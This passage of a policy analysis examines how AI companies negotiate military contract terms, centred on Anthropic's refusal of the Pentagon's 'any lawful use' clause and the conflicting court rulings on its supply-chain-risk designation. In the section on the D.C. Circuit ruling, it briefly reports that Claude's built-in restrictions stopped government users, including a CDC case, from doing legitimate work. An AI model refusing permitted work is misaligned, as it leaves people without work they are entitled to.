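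In October 2025, The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported on leaked documents about the deal. They wrote that Google and Amazon could not restrict Israel's use of their services, even if it violated their terms of service, and would face penalties if they tried. Google has said that Israeli ministries agreed to follow its usage policy. Both accounts could be true if the policy formally applies but Google cannot enforce it by withdrawing the service.

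Microsoft, which did not win a Nimbus contract, cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's Defense Ministry in September 2025, after The Guardian reported that Israeli military intelligence was using its cloud to store intercepted Palestinian phone calls. According to the reports on Nimbus, Google and Amazon had given up the right to do this in their contracts.

Israel got these terms without being a dominant buyer. The whole contract is worth less than 0.2 percent of Amazon's 2025 revenue. As in the example of Firm A and Firm B, competition for a contract may be enough to make large companies give up control over how a customer uses their products.

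Nimbus is also evidence that common terms do not turn suppliers into one system. Google and Amazon reportedly have the same obligation to Israel, but they remain competitors and run separate clouds. The terms limit when the companies can leave but give Israel no say over what they build for other customers.

### Who coordinates the suppliers

The Pentagon has coordinated its own buying more than it has coordinated the companies. In a separate memorandum in January, Hegseth made Emil Michael the department's only chief technology officer and abolished three committees that had shared the work. Holland & Knight lists six organizations that Michael's office now leads, including CDAO. Companies that once dealt with several parts of the department increasingly deal with a single authority.

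In March, OpenAI announced that the Pentagon would also set up a working group of AI company leaders, cloud providers and department officials. OpenAI expected the group to discuss new AI capabilities, privacy and security. These discussions could help rivals adopt common practices, but would not by themselves combine the companies' systems or staff.

On October 4, President Trump announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The task force is the most obvious candidate to coordinate all of this work. Clayton's office already shared responsibility under NSPM-11 for the data and model exchanges, the intelligence agencies' purchasing rules and a common strategy for managing AI risks.

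But the director of national intelligence does not run the Pentagon's purchasing, and the agreements with AI companies came before the task force. To coordinate the companies, the task force would need some power to divide work among them, move staff between them or decide which models they release. There is no public evidence that it has such powers.

The government's own policies also do not look like the work of one office directing all its AI suppliers. On June 5, Trump told national security agencies to remove vendors' ability to prevent the use of their systems. Twelve days later, the GSA published a draft that no longer stopped vendors' models from refusing requests. The two policies differ, but they can coexist because national security and civilian agencies have different needs.

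### Contract or statute

Tillipman argues that Congress and the courts should settle questions about surveillance and lethal force, because contracts are a poor place to do it. The administration is removing many standard procurement rules, which makes the terms of each deal more important. She points out that Altman used social media to announce OpenAI's new limits on surveillance. The public should not have to rely on a chief executive's posts to learn when the military may monitor Americans.

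The example of Firm A and Firm B suggests another reason to prefer a statute. If Congress prohibited a use, a company that refused to permit it would not lose contracts to a rival that was willing. The law would also apply when the Pentagon used an open model or built its own. All suppliers would still work under common terms, but Congress would set those terms, and they would bind the government too.

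People disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon, as Tan notes, so a statutory ban could miss dangerous systems or cover defenses that already work well. Congress might also be slow to correct a bad definition. Agencies can change a directive or a contract much faster, but that also makes those limits less secure.

To avoid the problem of definition, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to adopt a "five-second rule" to ensure that a person has time to consider an AI weapon's proposed action. In Michael's example of a hypersonic missile, the military has 90 seconds to respond, which easily leaves room for one five-second pause. But if an operator had to consider 18 missiles one after another, the pauses alone would take all 90 seconds. The law would need an exception for such cases or a way to approve several actions together.

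In April, Axios reported that Congress was far from passing limits on military AI, although advocates hoped to include some in the annual defense bill for fiscal 2027. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, also wanted more openness about companies' dealings with the Pentagon. Lawmakers were still working on the bill in early December, so it had not yet changed the Pentagon's contracts.

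Trump has made it harder for Congress to learn how those contracts work. An executive order of November 20 requires federal contractors to tell the White House and the contracting agency immediately about congressional requests concerning their work with the executive branch, Crowell & Moring reported. Contractors must also follow instructions to withhold communications that officials consider privileged. If a committee asked OpenAI how the Pentagon interprets the company's surveillance limits, the administration would learn of the request immediately and could try to block part of the answer.

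## Whether a firm can refuse the government's terms

Anthropic is the only leading AI developer known to have rejected the Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause and stood by its refusal. The Pentagon responded by shutting Claude out of military work. For about a month, the administration also tried to cut the company off from all federal agencies and military contractors. One court ruled these measures illegal, while another upheld the military exclusion under a different law. So far, Anthropic has kept most of its business outside the Pentagon.

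### Two limits and an ultimatum

By January 2026, Anthropic had dropped many of its restrictions for military users, who could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The company still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated these facts as undisputed in its August ruling.

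The argument began in the fall of 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit all lawful uses. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, then exchanged emails and draft contract language from December to early March.

Amodei gave practical reasons for both limits. He did not think Claude was reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill people. He also thought AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law did not address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

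Pentagon spokesperson Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in either of the uses Anthropic prohibited: mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). The dispute was therefore mostly about who would decide whether a particular use was prohibited.

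One of the two incidents that made Michael distrust Anthropic was a meeting on December 4. By his account, the company's leaders told officials that they would have to call Anthropic in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Michael took this as a demand for a role in approving military operations. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role beyond its usage policy.

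Michael was also concerned that an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation, which press reports identified as the January 3 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the question raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

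On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei. According to an Anthropic executive's undisputed account, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. But he said other vendors had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses.

Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without its restrictions.

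The government never used the act against Anthropic, so nobody knows whether it would have worked. The act clearly lets the president change the order in which a company serves its customers, but it may not let him make a company sell on terms it offers nobody. Overriding the two limits in the contract would have been fairly simple, since Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them on military systems. Forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude to accept requests it refused would have been harder, because the company's engineers would have had to build something new.

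Judge Rita Lin, who heard the case in California, thought the two threats contradicted each other, because one treated Anthropic as essential to national security and the other as a danger to it. The threats are partly compatible, since a military that relies heavily on a supplier has more to fear if the supplier is unreliable. But officials who believed a company might sabotage its software would have little reason to force it to supply more.

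### The order to stop using Claude

Amodei publicly refused on February 26. He wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted.

President Trump announced the first penalty at 3:47 p.m. the next day. In a social media post, he called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. He threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company did not help during that period.

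Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was having Anthropic designated a supply-chain risk. He also said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, though he expected Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

The formal designations followed on March 3, but Michael kept negotiating. On March 4, after seeing Anthropic's latest draft, he wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close". They did not reach an agreement, and on March 9 Anthropic sued in California and petitioned the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

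### The two supply-chain laws

Hegseth used two laws, and their differences explain much of why the rulings differed. One, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, began as a measure Congress passed in 2010 out of concern that global supply chains left military systems open to attack. It covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it.

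The other law, section 4713 of title 41, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It covers "any person" and includes the broader word "manipulate". Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* that a company contesting an exclusion under this law has to petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
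|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add a function or otherwise subvert | Sabotage, maliciously add a function or otherwise manipulate |
| What it protects | National security systems | Information technology more broadly |
| Advance notice to the company | Not required by the statute | Required unless the matter is urgent |
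| Result for Anthropic | Lin set the designation aside | The D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion |

Either law lets the Pentagon exclude a company from covered purchases, as a contractor or subcontractor, if the secretary first finds that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Neither law let Hegseth stop military contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic, and the government's lawyers conceded in California that his order had no statutory basis.

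The Pentagon could have ended its agreements with Anthropic through ordinary procurement rules. The designation went further by barring contractors from using Claude in what they sold to the Pentagon. The government had never before applied the section 3252 label to an American company, according to Lin's first ruling, *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*.

### Whether Claude was a security risk

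In her first ruling, on March 26, Lin issued a preliminary injunction, an order that blocks a measure while a case continues. She rejected what she called the "Orwellian notion" that the government could brand an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with it. MacKenzie noted in *Court Blocks Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Designation* that Lin delayed the order for a week to give the government time to appeal.

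Her final judgment came on August 27. The Pentagon's whole case for the designation rested on a four-page memorandum by Michael, who warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Anthropic answered with evidence that once Claude is on a military system, the company cannot see what users ask, change the model or turn it off. To update Claude, it has to train a new version, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it.

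The government did not dispute this. Its lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might hide something harmful in a future version. Lin replied that many technology suppliers could do the same, and noted that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. She concluded that section 3252 was meant for covert acts, while Anthropic had stated its limits openly. "Trust" was the only concern specific to Anthropic, and she did not think a company became a potential adversary by asking questions or insisting on contract terms.

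Lin also found serious procedural errors. Pentagon rules require the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael did it instead, while he was negotiating with the company. Hegseth told Congress that less intrusive measures were unavailable but did not explain which ones he had considered.

Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, agreed with Lin that the words "national security" should not end judicial review, but thought she gave too little weight to the risk of relying on a vendor that keeps control over lawful military uses.

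The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to that concern, and a three-judge panel ruled 2-1 for the Pentagon on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that Anthropic shapes what Claude will do each time it trains a new version, and that this could count as manipulating a product to deny some of its functions, even if the company had good intentions. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion's explanation that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

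The majority did not think the absence of a remote off switch settled the matter, because the Pentagon would need new versions of the model. Katsas had raised this at the May hearing, saying that AI three months later would be "totally different from the AI of today" (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026)).

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the majority also noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped government users from doing what they wanted. The known example in the California record concerns the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian agency using the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix that problem. The episode shows that a model's training can interfere with legitimate work,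 but it is weak evidence that Anthropic would sabotage a military system.

Judge Karen Henderson, who had called the designation a "spectacular overreach" at the hearing, dissented. She read the 2018 law as covering only intentionally subversive and deceptive acts, because it lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage". She thought Congress did not mean the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits that the government dislikes.

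In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words suggest a different purpose. The text partly supports both sides. Congress clearly widened the range of people who could pose a risk when it changed "an adversary" to "any person", but that change does not settle whether they have to act dishonestly.

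The majority's reading could apply to many other AI companies. OpenAI, for example, says it controls its own filters on Pentagon work. Anthropic had only a limited monitoring tool on military systems, which could not block requests, and Anthropic could not see its results. OpenAI may therefore have more technical power to interfere than Anthropic did. If so, the Pentagon's choice of which company to designate depended less on technical control than on which company accepted its contract terms.

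### Whether the government punished speech

The two courts also disagreed about why the government acted. To win a claim of unlawful retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech.

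Lin ruled for Anthropic on all of these points. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance", and Michael had complained in a memorandum that it was becoming more hostile in the press. The Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's limits for about two years without calling them a security risk, and had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month review. Officials announced the penalties the day after Amodei publicly criticized their demand.

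The government replied that if Amodei's statement had been the real problem, Michael would not have kept negotiating after it. Lin thought Michael's emails suggested the opposite. She inferred that officials were willing to make a deal privately but wanted to make a public example of the company first.

The appeals court agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy of AI safety. But it found that the Pentagon excluded Claude because the company rejected a contract term that officials considered essential, not because it supported more regulation.

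The courts reviewed somewhat different actions, because Lin also considered the two social media posts, which provided some of the clearest evidence of retaliation. But the same officials imposed both designations on the same day, so the different laws cannot fully explain the disagreement.

The appeals court's explanation is in some ways more worrying for other companies than Lin's. If Lin is right about the motive, a company that refuses quietly might avoid the same punishment, but on the appeals court's account, refusing an essential term, even politely, can be enough to bring it on. Henderson warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated too.

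The courts also disagreed about whether Anthropic had a fair chance to respond. Lin held that officials should have notified the company before imposing the penalties, since it could have corrected Michael's mistaken belief that Anthropic had access to models on military systems. The appeals court held that the Pentagon could act first because the matter was urgent. It added that any error was harmless, because the Pentagon sent its supporting materials on March 19, let Anthropic respond and rejected the company's objections on June 3.

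This matters because a company can lose customers while it waits. The Pentagon answered Anthropic's objections three months after the designation, and the courts took about six months to rule on the merits. A small company with a winning case might go out of business before the ruling.

### What the rulings allow now

The final rulings can both stand. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower law. The Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the court's ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from Defense Department work.

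Lin's judgment applies to the section 3252 designation, Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings with Anthropic, and agencies that followed the president's order. She found a permanent injunction appropriate and refused to delay it. Neither court requires any agency to buy Claude.

| Use of Claude | Position after both rulings |
|---|---|
| The Pentagon's own systems | Excluded under section 4713 |
| Contractors' work for the Pentagon | Excluded under section 4713 |
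| Contractors' unrelated work | Allowed |
| Civilian agencies | Allowed if the agency chooses to use it |

Lin's ruling is harder to enforce against informal pressure. She noted that the Pentagon has broad freedom to choose its contractors, so it could punish one that works with Anthropic by quietly giving the next order to another company. The contractor might never learn why, and Anthropic would have trouble proving the reason in court.

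On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or a bad motive. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the case was still open in mid-November, and there was no sign of a decision on the petition by early December.

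Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a prediction, and the court could rehear the case and still rule against Anthropic. The government can also keep contesting Lin's rulings. It appealed her preliminary injunction in April, but both sides asked to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

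### What refusal cost Anthropic

Anthropic's clearest loss was military business. The Pentagon cancelled its agreement with the company and replaced Claude on its classified systems, but Anthropic's overall sales kept growing.

Civilian agencies reacted quickly to the president's post. The General Services Administration suspended Claude on its AI platform for federal agencies. The Treasury said it was ending all use of Anthropic's products, and the State Department told staff to remove the company even where it was a subcontractor. The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission denied a request to authorize Claude. The agency that manages the country's nuclear weapons issued stop-work orders to Anthropic.

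These agencies had no separate dispute with Anthropic. Their quick response is strong evidence that a president can turn one department's contract dispute into a loss of customers across the government, at least until a court intervenes.

After Lin's injunction, the administration removed the labels she had blocked and allowed government employees and contractors to keep using Claude, according to PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*. The separate military exclusion under section 4713 remained in force because the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend it.

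Anthropic's next model, Mythos, gave officials another reason to work with the company. On April 7, Anthropic announced a project to use the model, which has strong cybersecurity skills, to find and fix weaknesses in software. Ten days later, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed possible collaboration. Lin's August ruling cites press reports from around that time that the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA had begun using Mythos.

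If the reports are right, a Defense Department agency was using Anthropic's newest model while the department was removing the company's products as a security risk. A company evidently loses less by refusing the government's terms when the government wants something only that company can offer. The case is weaker evidence that a company with an ordinary model could refuse them too.

### How rivals and their employees responded

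The other AI companies did not join Anthropic in refusing the Pentagon, and OpenAI and Google accepted versions of the clause that Anthropic had rejected. Relations between the companies were also poor. In an internal memo that reached the press in March, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater".

Some of the rivals' employees did support Anthropic. A group from OpenAI and Google filed a brief on its side in the D.C. Circuit, saying they were acting in their personal capacities. In California, 38 people who worked at major AI companies told Lin that the government's actions would discourage experts from openly debating the technology's risks.

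Anthropic had far more outside support in court than the Pentagon. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) lists 15 briefs from outside groups and individuals on Anthropic's side. Those filing included 149 former judges, retired senior military officers, Catholic theologians and the former defense secretary Leon Panetta. Thayer filed the only outside brief for the Pentagon. No rival developer of frontier models filed a brief there in its own name, but trade groups representing technology companies did.

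The rivals may have stayed out of the case because they feared the Pentagon, or because they stood to win the work Anthropic had lost. The employees' brief still matters for judging the companies' independence, because it suggests that Pentagon contracts had not led all their technical staff to adopt the Pentagon's view, contrary to what Galbraith's theory of shared goals would predict.

### Google and Project Maven

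Google suffered much less when it withdrew from Project Maven in 2018. In June, after staff protests, it announced that it would not renew its contract, which involved using AI to analyze drone footage. It then published principles ruling out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms. In October, it dropped out of the competition for JEDI, the Pentagon's planned cloud contract, saying that it could not be sure the work would fit its principles and that it lacked some required security certifications.

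The Pentagon did not designate Google a security risk or tell contractors to avoid it. In 2022, it included Google in the shared cloud contract that replaced JEDI. Trump was also president in 2018, so who was president does not by itself explain why Anthropic was treated differently.

The two refusals differed in ways that probably mattered more. Google finished its contract and left, so the Pentagon could hand the work to another company. Anthropic wanted to stay while keeping two limits on how the military used Claude, which was already part of classified systems. Michael objected to a company being able to keep affecting military decisions through such conditions, which it could not do if it left and took its product with it.

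However, Anthropic also offered to leave and to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. If the Pentagon had worried only about losing control over its operations, accepting that offer would have resolved most of its concern. The government's best reply is that Claude could have returned through contractors' products. The designation prevented this, but Lin pointed out that Michael's memorandum had not mentioned this risk and that ordinary procurement rules offered ways to handle it.

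Google's refusal did not last. In February 2025, it removed the pledges on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles. It has since supplied AI for GenAI.mil and agreed to classified work, reportedly on terms that give it less control than OpenAI has.

Google changed its principles a year before the designation, so fear of being punished as Anthropic was cannot explain the change. Competition for military contracts, a change in management's views and greater concern about China are all plausible causes. Google's history is evidence that a company can refuse once and remain welcome at the Pentagon, and that a voluntary limit can disappear even without punishment if the company's leaders no longer want it.

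### The request to pause cryptography research

A newer dispute was over research rather than the terms of a military contract. In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the methods that secure digital messages and transactions. It also wanted to limit further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. The companies had already told the government about weaknesses their AI systems had found.

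Anthropic and OpenAI did not announce a pause in their joint statement on December 5. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

This was at most a partial refusal. The companies did not publicly accept the main request, but they may have slowed some work privately. They may have restricted access as a concession to the NSA, or they might have done so anyway, because publishing details of a serious weakness before anyone can fix it would endanger their own customers as well as the government.

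The request bears on whether the government can make AI companies withhold something it is not buying. Anthropic received the request even though the Pentagon had excluded Claude from its supply chain, so the NSA's influence over the company did not depend on an ordinary military contract. Officials had expert knowledge of cryptography and could appeal to a shared interest in security. They could also threaten other government action, although there is no public evidence that they did.

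The joint response is also notable because the Pentagon had negotiated military terms with each company separately. If only one company had continued its research, officials could have asked it why its rival was more cooperative. A shared position makes that harder and gives each company less reason to fear that the other will gain by giving way. It is too early to tell whether either company will face consequences for the statement.

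### How far one case can be generalized

Anthropic was unusually well placed to refuse the Pentagon's terms. It had fast-growing civilian sales, investors the Pentagon relied on, enough money for a long court fight and a new model that several agencies wanted. A start-up that sold mainly to military contractors would have none of these advantages, and might have to accept the terms before a judge could hear its case.

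The administration also made its motives unusually easy to challenge. Trump and Hegseth announced the broadest penalties in angry social media posts before the Pentagon had completed the required paperwork, and Lin relied heavily on those posts. A more careful official could give a company less work over time without saying why, leaving it little evidence of retaliation. Most such cases would never become public, so a search for open refusals will miss some companies that gave way under pressure.

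Refusal was also harder than usual because the dispute became public during active military operations and Claude was the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified systems. Officials had more reason to insist on their terms than they would have with a new supplier. A company that declines its first military contract, before anyone has built a system around its product, would probably face less resistance.

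The next company to refuse may also have less bargaining power, because the Pentagon now has agreements for classified work with eight companies. Unless the full D.C. Circuit reverses the September ruling, officials will know that section 4713 can cover a company that openly enforces its own limits. In February, Anthropic could reasonably doubt that the government would use such a law against an American supplier. Any company considering a refusal now has to account for that possibility.
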